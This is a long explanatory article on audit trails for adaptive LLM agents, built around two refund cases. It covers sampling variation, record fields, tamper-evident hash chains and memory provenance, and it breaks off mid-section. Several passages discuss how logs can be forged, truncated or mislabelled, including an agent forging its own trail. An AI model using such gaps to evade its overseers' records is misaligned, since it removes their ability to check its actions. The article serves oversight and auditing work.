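# Audit trails for adaptive AI: recording and reviewing decisions that differ between similar interactions

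## Why similar interactions end differently, and what an audit trail is

An audit trail is a chronological record that nobody can change unnoticed and that lets someone other than the operator review what a system did. Accounting, health care and card payments all rely on such trails. Systems built on large language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text and generate text in reply, pose a difficulty that ledgers do not, because the same request can end in different ways. The cause may be chance, the servers, something the system stored weeks earlier, a setting an engineer changed, or something in the outside world.

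Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a support agent, with tools to look up orders, issue refunds and hand cases to staff. Two customers write in on the same afternoon, saying in the same words that an order arrived damaged and that they want a refund. The agent refunds customer A but passes customer B to a human, who replies two days later. B hears about A's refund and complains, and someone at the shop has to explain why the two cases were handled differently.

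### How a language model produces a reply

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For each call, the model receives a context made up of the instructions, the conversation, any retrieved documents and memory, the descriptions of its tools and the results those tools have returned. From this context it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the calculation repeats.

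Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, work this through for a refund request. They shrink the vocabulary to four entries and let each entry stand for a whole action, with scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of entry *i*, with score *z*, is

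p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all entries *j*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature piles probability onto the highest score and a high one spreads it out:

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
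| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A greedy decoder always picks the most probable entry, so the agent would look up the order every time. This is roughly what "temperature zero" means in practice, since the formula is undefined at zero. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the entry whose segment contains that number. If the number is 0.70 at temperature 1, it falls between 0.637 and 0.839, and the agent escalates. At temperature 0.5, the same number falls below 0.869, and the agent looks up the order.

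The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output behaves like chance. The generator starts from a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers if the same number of draws are taken in the same order. Sampled text is therefore repeatable in principle. If two copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set by training), context and generator state, and the arithmetic runs identically on both, they choose the same first token. Their contexts are then still equal for the second token, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that demonstrates this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model. The two copies should sample identical sequences on an ordinary processor with matching software versions.

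A standard model computes the scores for possible next tokens through a fixed series of numerical operations. Deliberate randomness enters afterwards, when the system uses those scores to draw a token. A reasoning trace, the text that some models write while working towards an answer, is also a sequence of tokens drawn this way, so a single different draw early in the trace can change everything the model writes after it.

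### From one reply to a chain of actions

In a plain chatbot a different draw often means a different turn of phrase, and nobody needs to review that. An agent turns its output into actions. Hydari and Iqbal describe the information available to an agent at a given moment as a state with five parts:

S = (goal, conversation, memory, tools, environment)

For customer B, the agent's goal is to settle the refund dispute, and it has the conversation so far to work from. Its memory holds the refund policy and account history that the software has retrieved. Its tools are order lookup, refund, credit and escalation. The environment includes the order database, the clock and the length of the support queue, none of which the agent controls.

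One round of the agent's work goes as follows. The software assembles a context from the state, which may leave out a good deal of it. The model and decoder generate an output from that context. A parser (the code that reads the output) converts it into an action, such as a call to the order-lookup tool with an order number. The tool carries out the action and returns an observation, say that the parcel arrived on Monday. The software adds the output, the action and the observation to the state, and the next round begins:

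state → output → action → observation → new state

The token-by-token loop therefore runs inside an outer loop of actions and observations, where a small difference in tokens can grow. A call to look up an order and a call to escalate a case may begin with the same characters and diverge at a single token. After that token, the agent performs a different action, receives a different observation and works from a different state for the rest of the interaction. The chance of divergence also compounds with each action, so an agent that needs five actions in a row, and has a 95 per cent chance of taking the usual one each time, completes the usual path only about 77 per cent of the time.

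Hydari and Iqbal describe the output of a round in two ways. Before anyone fixes the generator's starting point, the output is a sample from a probability distribution set by the state and the decoder settings. An investigator needs this distribution to learn what the agent tends to do. Once the generator's state is known, along with the weights, the context and the computing environment, the output is a deterministic function of its inputs, and recovering what the agent did to B requires that function.

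### Where the two refund cases could have parted

Sampling is only one of the things that could have made A's interaction differ from B's. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into layers and ask what an operator could hold fixed in each.

At the sampling layer, the agent had the same probabilities for both customers but drew different numbers. A seed does help here, provided that the model, the context and the decoder settings are also the same. It fixes the draws but not the probabilities, so a shared seed doesn't guarantee equal treatment for customers whose contexts differ at all. Suppose the shop used one seed for everybody and the decisive draw was 0.65. In the table for temperature 1, the probability of an order lookup is 0.637, so B's case goes to a human. If the different name and order number in A's context raised that probability to 0.66, the same draw would send A towards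 a refund.

Model serving can also cause differences. The provider's machines may compute slightly different probabilities for what looks like the same prompt because the model version changed, the provider routed the request to other hardware, or other customers' requests shared the server at that moment. These shifts are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two tokens are nearly tied or a random draw lands close to a boundary. Setting a seed does not remove them, because the seed affects only the draw, and the probabilities are computed before it. Some commercial services offer a seed setting but describe repeatability as best-effort. A company that runs its own model can make results more repeatable by controlling software versions, numerical routines and the grouping of requests.

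Context construction may be the most likely cause of a complaint like B's, because the customer cannot see it. B typed the same sentence as A, but the model received much more than that sentence. Perhaps the software attached a stored note from an earlier chat in which B disputed a charge, the document search returned last year's refund policy, or the refund tool was missing from B's list of tools. In any of these cases, the two model calls had different inputs, so matching their random seeds would not make them the same call. To repeat B's call, an investigator has to restore the whole context as it was, including any stored note. To explain the note, the investigator also has to trace where it came from.

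The parsing and orchestration layer is the code around the model. Suppose the model produced a refund call for both customers, but wrote B's amount as text where the refund tool expected a number. The validator rejected the call, a retry timed out, and the fallback rule sent the case to staff. The escalation then came from the fallback rule, and a reviewer would be wrong to blame the model's judgement. If a sampled token caused the formatting error, a seed could reproduce that token under matched conditions, but it would not reproduce the timeout or the effect of a validator update made between the two cases.

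Tool results or the environment can differ between two interactions even when everything upstream is the same. For example, the database might list A's parcel as delivered and B's as still in transit. The lookup for B might fail, or the return window might close at midnight between the two requests. Fixing the random seed does not prevent these differences. An investigator can only control for them by replacing the live tool results with recorded or simulated ones.

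Hydari and Iqbal's last layer is the business outcome, such as a refund or a two-day wait. It combines the differences from earlier layers and adds no new ones. They advise recording the whole course of an interaction, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where the variation entered.

### What makes a system adaptive

If A and B got different results only by chance, the shop's system was the same for both, and a third customer with the same context will face the same odds. A system's results can vary in this way without the system adapting. It adapts when something about it changes between interactions.

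Part of the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is that it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (Article 3(1), quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, 2025). A recital, which is an introductory paragraph that guides the reading of the articles, explains that adaptiveness "refers to self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use" (European Commission, *Recital 12*). According to the guidelines, a system that has adapted may give different results than before for the same inputs. They add that the "may" in Article 3 makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that never changes after release can still be an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

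It is less clear what counts as "self-learning". A model whose weights the provider keeps updating from customer conversations fits easily. The shop's agent is harder to classify if its weights never change and it only reads a stored note about B. The model has learned nothing, yet the agent now treats B differently because of an earlier conversation. The recital refers to the *system* changing and the guidelines to its *behaviour* changing, and both wordings could cover a memory store outside the model. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system also mentions adaptiveness, gives as examples recommender systems that adapt to individual preferences and voice recognition that adapts to a user's voice. Both examples describe what the user experiences, regardless of the mechanism. The broad reading, which includes stored memory, seems more natural, but none of these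 texts settles the question for language models with memory.

The broad reading of "adaptive" is the useful one for reviewing decisions. An adaptive system is then one whose behaviour changes in use, through stored memory, accumulated context, configuration changes or further training. Configuration means the model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), sampling settings, tools and routing rules in force at a given moment. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws a similar distinction between two ways organisations fit a model to a task: updating its weights, or leaving the model fixed and changing the prompts, document indexes, tools and safety rules around it. The paper calls for each such change to have a version, a date and a responsible person. Memory doesn't fit this scheme well, because the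 agent can write a note about B during a chat with no engineer involved and no release to approve.

What a reviewer has to look for depends on the mechanism. When the weights have changed, the shop needs to know which version answered B, and it can repeat B's interaction only if someone kept that version. When the weights are fixed, the version number is the same for A and B, or for B in March and June, so a reviewer who checks only that number will wrongly conclude that nothing changed.

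### An audit trail compared with an ordinary log

Most software already keeps logs. For B's request, the shop's application log might hold a timestamp, a success code, the response time in milliseconds and a line recording that the escalation tool ran. Developers keep such entries to find faults, and these entries show none. The context that the model received may have been discarded after a few seconds.

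Official definitions set a higher standard for an audit trail, though they use the terms inconsistently. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit trail* as a record that is "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation, from its start to its result. It defines an *audit log* more loosely, as a chronological record of system activities. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, treats the two terms as synonyms but holds both to the stricter standard, defining them as an "independently verifiable trail" that permits reconstruction and review. Whatever the shop calls its record, it is only a log unless an outsider can use it to work out how B's request turned into an escalation.

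Ojewale and colleagues adapt the idea to language models, asking for a chronological, tamper-evident and context-rich record that links technical facts to the human decisions behind them. They argue that existing developer tools record code versions, datasets and performance figures but often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. In one of their scenarios, which is close to the refund case, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators then need the model version, prompt templates, sampling settings and approvals in force at the time. In many organisations that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

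They propose a hash chain to make tampering evident. Each entry carries a short digest computed from its own content and the previous entry's digest, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The chain protects integrity, meaning that nobody has altered what the software recorded. It can't show completeness, because an entry the software never wrote leaves no gap. A bare chain also doesn't stop an operator who controls the whole file from recomputing the digests after an edit, which is a reason to add signatures or deposit digests with an outside party.

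### Three questions about one complaint

B's complaint raises three questions: what happened, why B's outcome differed from A's, and how often it would happen again. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Suppose the shop has an excellent audit trail, and it shows that the model version and settings were the same for both customers, that only B's context contained the note about a disputed charge, and that the agent escalated B's case straight away. This record establishes what happened, but not that the note caused the escalation, because the two contexts also differed in name and order number, and the draws differed too. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit for their own proposal, writing that audit trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In their mortgage scenario, the bank still has to analyse its logs and interview staff to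 learn why the customer received bad advice.

To find the cause, the shop can run B's request many times with the note and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. Suppose 30 in 100 runs end in escalation with the note and 10 in 100 without it. The note clearly raises the risk, but it may not have caused B's escalation. Even if the note never prevents an escalation, about 10 of those 30 would have happened anyway, and B's may have been one of them. The experiment also cannot show that the note was in B's context that afternoon, which only the record can establish.

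The experiment does not give the frequency among real customers either, because that depends on how many of them have such a note. If one customer in fifty has one, and the rest resemble the runs without it, the shop's overall escalation rate is 10.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if nobody has a note. A manager who watches only the overall rate would see almost no change, even though the note triples the risk for customers who have one. The overall rate would also be 10.4 per cent in a shop where memory plays no part and every customer has the same 10.4 per cent chance of escalation.

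Repeating B's interaction exactly can also mislead about how often the agent escalates. With the recorded context, the recorded seed and matching computing conditions, the agent escalates every time, because the shop has fixed all the inputs that determine the result. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy figures for temperature 1, the agent would escalate in about one in five fresh random draws from the same context.

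## What a record of one decision must contain

The shop needs a record of customer B's interaction before it can repeat the interaction or test how the stored note affected B. The table below shows such a record for one decision. In this version of events, the model requested a refund, a rule in the surrounding software held the request because B's account had an open dispute, and a member of staff approved it two days later. For each field, the last column gives the explanation of the difference between A and B that nobody can test without that field.

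| Field | B's record | Explanation that becomes untestable |
|---|---|---|
| Session, step, time | Session 4471, step 2, 14:32:07 UTC | A deadline passed, or a policy changed, between the two requests |
| Exact context | Standing instructions, B's message, refund policy, stored note about a disputed charge, tool descriptions, result of the order lookup | The model received different information about B |
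| Configuration | Model requested, model that answered, versions of the prompt, tools, parser and rules | The shop or the model's provider changed the system |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, no seed | The random draw went differently |
| Raw output | The text of a refund call | The model itself chose to escalate |
| Parsed action | Refund, order 5512, £80, accepted at the first attempt | The code misread the output or fell back on a default |
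| Authorisation | Rule 7, version 3: open dispute, hold for approval | A rule stopped the refund |
| Human approval | Staff member 12 saw the order and the dispute, and approved after two days | A person delayed or changed the result |
| Tool request and result | Refund request sent after approval; payment service confirmed £80 | The tool failed or returned something different |

The raw output rules out the stored note as the cause at this step, because the model issued a refund request even with the note in its context. A reviewer who saw only the context would probably suspect the note. The authorisation entry identifies the rule that held the request. Because the rule is ordinary code, the reviewer can run it once on each account and reproduce both results. If the shop had kept only the final status, "passed to staff", the model would have appeared to be the cause.

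Some of these fields are easy to record in a useless form. A reviewer can rebuild the context from a list of its parts ("template 12, customer 881") only if the old version of every part still exists and the assembly code hasn't changed. Saving the context as sent is safer, with an identifier for each memory entry so that a reviewer can trace its origin. The sampling settings are useful even without a seed, because random sampling could explain a difference between two decisions at temperature 1 but not under greedy decoding. An approval entry should include what the approver saw, because if the screen left out the dispute, the approval is no evidence that anyone considered it.

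### How one missing field can block a review

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, put the problem of missing fields formally. They consider rules that software can check against a record, such as "a refund on an account with an open dispute requires prior approval". Checking a rule π against a record L gives one of three results: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that the record cannot settle the question. Let F be the set of fields that the rule needs, and S the set of steps whose records could supply them. If any field in F is absent from the record of every step in S, then

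π(L) = ⊥

The refund rule needs the dispute status, the time of the payment and the time of the approval. Suppose the shop's log has everything except approval times. The approval on file for B could then have come before the payment or a day after it, and no number of further entries without approval times would show which. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and the proof adds little to the definitions. It is still useful before launch, when the shop can list the fields its rules need and check that its log format includes them.

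The result covers only rules that software can check. B's real complaint is that the shop should treat like cases alike, and someone has to judge whether two cases are alike.

The paper also separates two ways a log can fall short. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. Suppose B's interaction had four relevant actions: the order lookup, the refund request, the approval and the payment. A log that mentions all four has coverage of 4/4 = 1. If a reviewer needs five fields to reconstruct each action (name, time, arguments, result and caller) and the log keeps only names and times, its fidelity is 2/5 = 0.4.

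A log may describe every recorded action in full and still omit what happened between them. For example, an agent might request £800, hit a limit, and then request £80. If the log contains only the second request, the agent appears to have succeeded on its first attempt. The absence of a retry entry may mean either that the agent never retried or that the software doesn't record retries. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but they treat it as an open problem.

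### Approving a release and approving a refund

B's record identifies version 3 of rule 7 but not the person who put it into force. Ojewale and colleagues would record such decisions as separate entries. Their scheme has approvals (of a model version, for example), waivers that permit a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose, and attestations, which are formal statements about matters such as licensing or whether testing is complete. Each entry records the person, the reason, any conditions and the systems concerned, with references to supporting documents. An organisation can add its own requirements, such as an approval entry before every deployment.

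With entries like these, the shop could find out who approved the rule, when and on what grounds, but it would learn much less about B's own run. Nian and colleagues object that the scheme covers the life of a model, from training to monitoring, but not the tool calls, retries and fallbacks of a single run. The objection is mostly fair, although Ojewale and colleagues include entries for individual requests and triggered safety rules. Their demonstration software stores only hashes of the request and response, some technical details and an optional short preview, so details of a tool call would have to go into a free-form field. The two records complement each other as long as the record of B's run includes the rule's version number, which reviewers can use to find the approval.

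*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format closer to B's run. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Nobody is obliged to follow the proposal. The IETF lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission outside all of its publication streams. The August version expires in February 2027 and carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress.

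The draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. The model's name is optional. Temperature and seed have no fields of their own, although the first entry of a session should include a hash of the configuration and the agent's "operating parameters". A log could therefore meet every mandatory requirement without letting a reviewer test whether chance or a change of model explains B's result.

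One mandatory field shows whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The software must write an entry before refusing or escalating. In systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, it must write one entry before and another after every action that moves money. Sharif reasons that a log written afterwards can document a refund but cannot prove that a check came first.

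The label alone doesn't prove that an entry was written early, because software that writes an entry late can still mark it as early. The draft defines this as a breach of the format but can't prevent it. A dated token from an outside time-stamping service would show that the entry existed by a certain moment, which a reviewer could compare with the payment service's own record. Sharif estimates that getting such a token takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per entry, compared with about 2 milliseconds for hashing and signing.

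### What standard monitoring covers

The shop may already collect some of these fields through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the fields for one call to a model (a span is the record of one timed operation). They cover configuration and sampling fairly well. They have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps when a provider routes requests to a newer version without notice. They recommend recording temperature and other sampling settings, and call for the seed whenever the request included one.

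OpenTelemetry makes input messages, output messages, standing instructions and tool descriptions "opt-in", so the record omits them unless a developer switches them on. It warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be large. Logging software may also let users shorten the messages.

Suppose the shop kept the defaults, and the log shows 2,240 input tokens for A and 2,310 for B. A reviewer could infer that B's context was 70 tokens longer, roughly the length of a short note, but could not find out what the extra tokens were.

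OpenTelemetry also has a field for a prompt's name, which can serve as a configuration identifier only if the shop changes the name whenever it changes the wording. The client conventions have the status "Development", so their fields may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have since moved to a separate repository.

### What the measurements in *Auditable Agents* support

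Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, covering weaknesses in existing agents, the overhead of recording, and missing logs. All three rely on tools they helped develop. The paper covers only open-source projects and does not include a complete audit of any single system.

A scanner that examines source code without running it reported 617 security findings in six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept a model's output without validating it. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with gaps this basic are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit.

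That is plausible, but the scan did not measure what the projects record. A tool that runs any command it receives is dangerous, but it can still keep a perfect log of those commands. The raw count of 617 findings should also be treated with caution, since the scanner placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because the scanner had flagged privileges that the assistant gives its extensions on purpose.

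For evidence on overhead, the paper draws on Aegis, a program that intercepts a tool call after the model has chosen it and before it runs. Aegis extracts the text of the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 23.1 milliseconds, while the model's own reply typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

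A check before each action therefore need not slow an agent noticeably, which answers a common objection. The paper's breakdown of the delay lists extraction, a network round trip, classification and the rule check, but not writing the entry to permanent storage. The delay also excludes any wait for a person, which took two days in B's case. Aegis records the tool's name, arguments and output, the time and the rule's decision. For B, it would record the hold but not the stored note, because it doesn't keep the context.

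The experiments on missing logs used text that several agents wrote together. As each agent writes, a method called implicit execution tracing slightly shifts its token probabilities according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical mark in the text. An investigator with access to the key registry can estimate which agent wrote each passage and where authorship changed. With four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens correctly.

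In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution scores fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for other methods. This result is hard to judge because *Auditable Agents* leaves the scoring details to a separate paper. If the score were plain accuracy, guessing at random among four agents would average 25 per cent, but the other methods' near-zero results suggest a stricter score.

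None of this would help with B's complaint. The shop has one agent, nobody disputes which agent wrote the text, and nobody can tell from the text which rule held the refund. The method also works only if the operator installs it before the agents start writing. Nian and colleagues say that recovery can't check compliance with rules or repair a falsified record. They tested only accidental damage, and leave open how well the method would work if someone tried to remove the mark.

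### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Both Ojewale and colleagues and Sharif link entries in a hash chain. A hash function H turns text of any length into a short digest of fixed length. If r_i is entry number *i* and || means "joined to", the digest of each entry is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are usually written as 64 characters. This toy version is easier to follow by hand. Each entry is represented by a two-digit number, H is the remainder after division by 97, and the chain starts from h_0 = 00. B's chain has three entries: the refund request (27), the hold (45) and the approval (60).

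h_1 = remainder of 0027 = 27

h_2 = remainder of 2745 = 29

h_3 = remainder of 2960 = 50

Suppose that when the shop wrote the third entry, it also gave an outside party the number of entries (3) and the latest digest (50). The table shows what a reviewer would later find in five cases.

| What happened | Entries | Stored digests | Is the chain consistent? | Does it match the outside copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
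| Nothing | 27, 45, 60 | 27, 29, 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edited the hold | 27, 54, 60 | 27, 29, 50 | No, 2754 leaves 38 and not 29 | No, the recalculated chain ends in 77 |
| Someone edited the hold and recomputed the digests | 27, 54, 60 | 27, 38, 77 | Yes | No, 77 is not 50 |
| Someone deleted the approval | 27, 45 | 27, 29 | Yes | No, one entry is missing |
| The software never wrote the hold | 27, 60 | 27, 44 | Yes | Yes, because the outside party received 2 and 44 from the start |

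The toy function would be useless in practice, since it has only 97 possible digests and a forger could easily find a different entry with the same digest. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

Replaying the chain is not enough alone to show that a log is complete, because a chain that stops early is still valid, as the deleted approval shows. Ojewale and colleagues say that an auditor can use replay to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but to detect truncation the auditor must also know from another source where the chain should end.

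The outside party supplies that information without seeing any entries or learning anything about B. A reviewer can detect a rebuilt or shortened chain from the digest alone. The count shows which digest to compare once the log has grown, and how many entries are missing if it has shrunk. The outside party has to keep its old copies, not just the newest. Otherwise the shop could rebuild the first three entries, add a fourth and hand over the new total without raising suspicion. The shop can also still change entries it hasn't yet reported, so hourly reports leave up to an hour of entries exposed.

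Sharif's draft follows a similar plan. The last entry of a session contains a hash computed from the digests of all earlier entries, and the draft recommends storing that hash in a separate system. The hash does not cover the last entry itself, which also contains the number of entries, so it would make sense to store that number in the separate system too.

Nian and colleagues propose an integrity scale that rises from unprotected logs to append-only logs, hash chains and, at the top, signatures. The scale concerns changes to what the log contains, and signatures, like hash chains, cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote. A shop that holds its own signing key can also rebuild a chain and sign it again.

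To catch omissions, a reviewer needs a second source. Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the entries. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, which keeps an agent from forging its own trail.

These measures guard against the agent, but in B's case the shop is the party with a reason to hide something. Sharif's argument that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out doesn't apply to a gateway that the shop runs itself. An appendix to the draft suggests that a compliance team or an outside auditor keep a copy that nobody can edit, which is closer to a solution. The payment service's own list of refunds would also help, since a refund on that list with no entry in the shop's log points to an omission. However, a refund that the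 shop held and never paid wouldn't appear on the list.

### Storing the text or only its hash

A chain works equally well whether its entries contain B's full context or only a digest of it. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and uses digests for tool arguments, results and reasoning too. Operators who need the text must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. Ojewale and colleagues allow redacted summaries alongside the hashes, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open.

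In the draft's own example, six entries record a payment agent transferring £500. An outside reviewer can read the agent's version, the model, the available tools, the name of the payment policy and the clear result of a sanctions check. The amount is also readable, in a field meant for estimated costs. The entries show that the agent's confidence was 0.97 and that it considered two alternatives. The reviewer cannot read who received the money, the request that led to the payment, the agent's reasoning or what the alternatives were. A record of this kind for B would show that the case went to staff under a certain rule, but not what the stored note contained.

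A single digest of the whole context is also a poor way to compare two customers. A's and B's digests would differ even if the shop had treated them identically, because changing one character in a name changes the whole digest. Separate digests for each part of the context would be more useful. If the two refund policy digests match, the reviewer can rule out an outdated policy as the cause of the difference without reading the policy.

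A digest lets a reviewer check text that someone produces later. If the shop hands over what it claims was B's context, the reviewer can hash it and compare the result with the entry in the chain. A match confirms the text. The two versions must agree in every character, so Sharif prescribes one standard way of writing out the data before hashing. If the shop has deleted the text, the reviewer has nothing to compare with the digest.

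Hashing also may not keep a short text private, because an attacker can hash every candidate until one matches. If the hidden text is "refund, order 5512" followed by an amount of up to £500, there are only 50,000 possibilities, one for each penny. Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data is reasonable for a long and unpredictable text. For a short one, the shop can prevent the attack by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, as long as it stores that value securely and gives it to the reviewer.

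For B's complaint, the shop would do best to keep the full text in a restricted store, put its digest in the chain and report the chain's latest digest to an outside party. A reviewer with access to the store can then read the note about the disputed charge and check that nobody has rewritten it since the shop's first report. This works only while the shop keeps the text, which depends partly on data-protection law.

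## Tracing memory and other stored context across sessions

A matching digest shows that nobody has rewritten the note about customer B since the shop first reported it, but not whether the note was ever fair to B or which conversation it came from. The note is persistent state, meaning information that outlasts a session and can shape later ones. Other examples are summaries of past chats and the instruction files that some agents read at the start of every session.

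In the version of the refund case where the agent itself passed B to staff, B had written to the shop in March: "You've charged me twice for one order, and you did the same in January." The agent looked up the payments, found both duplicate charges and returned the money. By June, B's memory entry was "customer disputes charges often". When B asked for a refund on the damaged order, the software placed that entry in the context and the agent escalated. In this example, the agent would not have escalated without the entry, but no reviewer knows that yet.

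### How a remark becomes a memory

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, divides the life of a stored item into ten stages. Software observes something, writes it down, validates it, organises it, retrieves it and acts on it. Later it may update the item, forget it, audit its use or roll back its effects. B's remark lost information or changed meaning at several of these stages.

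At the end of the March chat, the software sent the transcript to a model with an instruction to list lasting facts about the customer. The model wrote "customer says we charged twice, in January and March". It left out the payment lookup, so the entry did not show that B was right. In a longer chat, some details might have been lost before this step, because software often condenses old turns when a conversation outgrows the context window. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite tests in which such condensing kept on average only 17 per cent of the constraints users had stated. They add that if the software then extracts memories from the condensed text, it stores paraphrasing errors as facts.

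The software could have checked the new entry against the payment records before using it. Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate" because few of the systems they surveyed check an entry before making it available.

In April, a nightly job merged B's entries to save space and produced "customer disputes charges often". The merged entry described B instead of recording what B had reported. It changed two occasions to "often" and reporting an error to "disputing", and it dropped the dates.

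In June, the software searched B's entries for those closest in meaning to the new message, and a message about a refund is close in meaning to an entry about charges. An entry about five years of trouble-free orders might have scored lower and not been retrieved, so the selection can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Ding and colleagues observe that retrieval benchmarks mostly measure whether a system retrieves the right content, not whether that content should apply to the task. In this case, B's billing history had little bearing on whether a parcel arrived damaged.

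The software then put the entry next to the refund policy, under a heading such as "known about this customer". The model received four words with no date or source. After the escalation, the software might store "refund request passed to staff". At the next merge, that note would look like new evidence of a difficult customer, although it would exist only because of the April entry.

Ding and colleagues describe a complete entry as a record with eight fields:

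s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

| Field | Meaning | A complete entry for B |
|---|---|---|
| v, value | The content | Customer reported two duplicate charges, both confirmed |
| a, authority | What permits the entry to influence an action | Shop policy on billing checks |
| c, scope | The people, tasks and period it applies to | B, billing questions only |
| m, mutability | How it may change | A newer version may replace it |
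| p, provenance | Its sources and the steps that produced it | January and March chats, payment lookups, April merge |
| r, recoverability | Links to the decisions it influenced | June escalation |
| k, actionability | Evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment | Evidence |
| τ, time | A timestamp | 2 April |

Most memory systems explicitly store only the value, according to the survey. For B, even the value was wrong.

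### What merging does to the source of a claim

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) measures how often software loses the source of a claim when it turns conversations into memories. The researchers built 350 pairs from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and telecom companies. In one half of each pair, the user states a claim directly; in the other, the same claim comes from elsewhere, such as a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never endorses it. Under the test's rules, only the user's own statement permits a later action, such as updating the user's profile.

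Zhan and colleagues had seven models turn these conversations into memories, each under seven sets of instructions. They adapted five of the sets from existing memory systems, and they had another model judge the results. They call it "authority collapse" when a memory keeps a claim but loses the limits the source placed on using that claim.

Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided it only by storing none of the 350 unendorsed claims. On average, the software omitted 74.0 per cent of those claims, stored 8.2 per cent with their limits intact, and stored 17.8 per cent in a form that implied too much authority. About two in three stored claims had thus lost their limits. The average share of all unendorsed claims stored with too much authority ranged from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 30.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.5's figure was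 low largely because it stored so few claims.

When Zhan and colleagues told the software which claim to keep, the share of unendorsed claims stored with too much authority rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent. It fell to 9.9 per cent when the instructions also required the software to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement. They conclude that the main weakness lies in the underlying models. That seems too strong, since one added requirement removed more than four-fifths of the errors. The shop could add the same requirement to its own instructions, although it couldn't tell the software in advance which remark would matter in June.

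The group also tested what agents do with such memories. When a memory's source was removed, agents took the forbidden action in 50.3 per cent of cases and the equivalent permitted action in 49.4 per cent. The rates are similar largely because the test was designed so that the model could not tell the cases apart from the memory's wording. A reviewer who has only that wording cannot tell them apart either. Naming the source in the text reduced forbidden actions to 40.5 per cent. A separate label stating the memory's authority reduced them to 5.8 per cent, without reducing permitted ones.

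Those labels were correct by construction. In a full run with one selected set of models, labels predicted by a model reduced forbidden actions from 59 in 350 pairs to none. Only 70 of these pairs were held out for testing, and zero forbidden actions in 70 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent.

The experiment is less informative about how "twice" became "often", because the judge had to count a claim as omitted if the memory kept only part of it or changed a concrete value. Some of the 74 per cent may therefore be claims that the software stored in distorted form.

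### What a reviewer can learn in September

Suppose B's complaint reaches an outside reviewer in September, and that a member of staff corrected B's entry in July.

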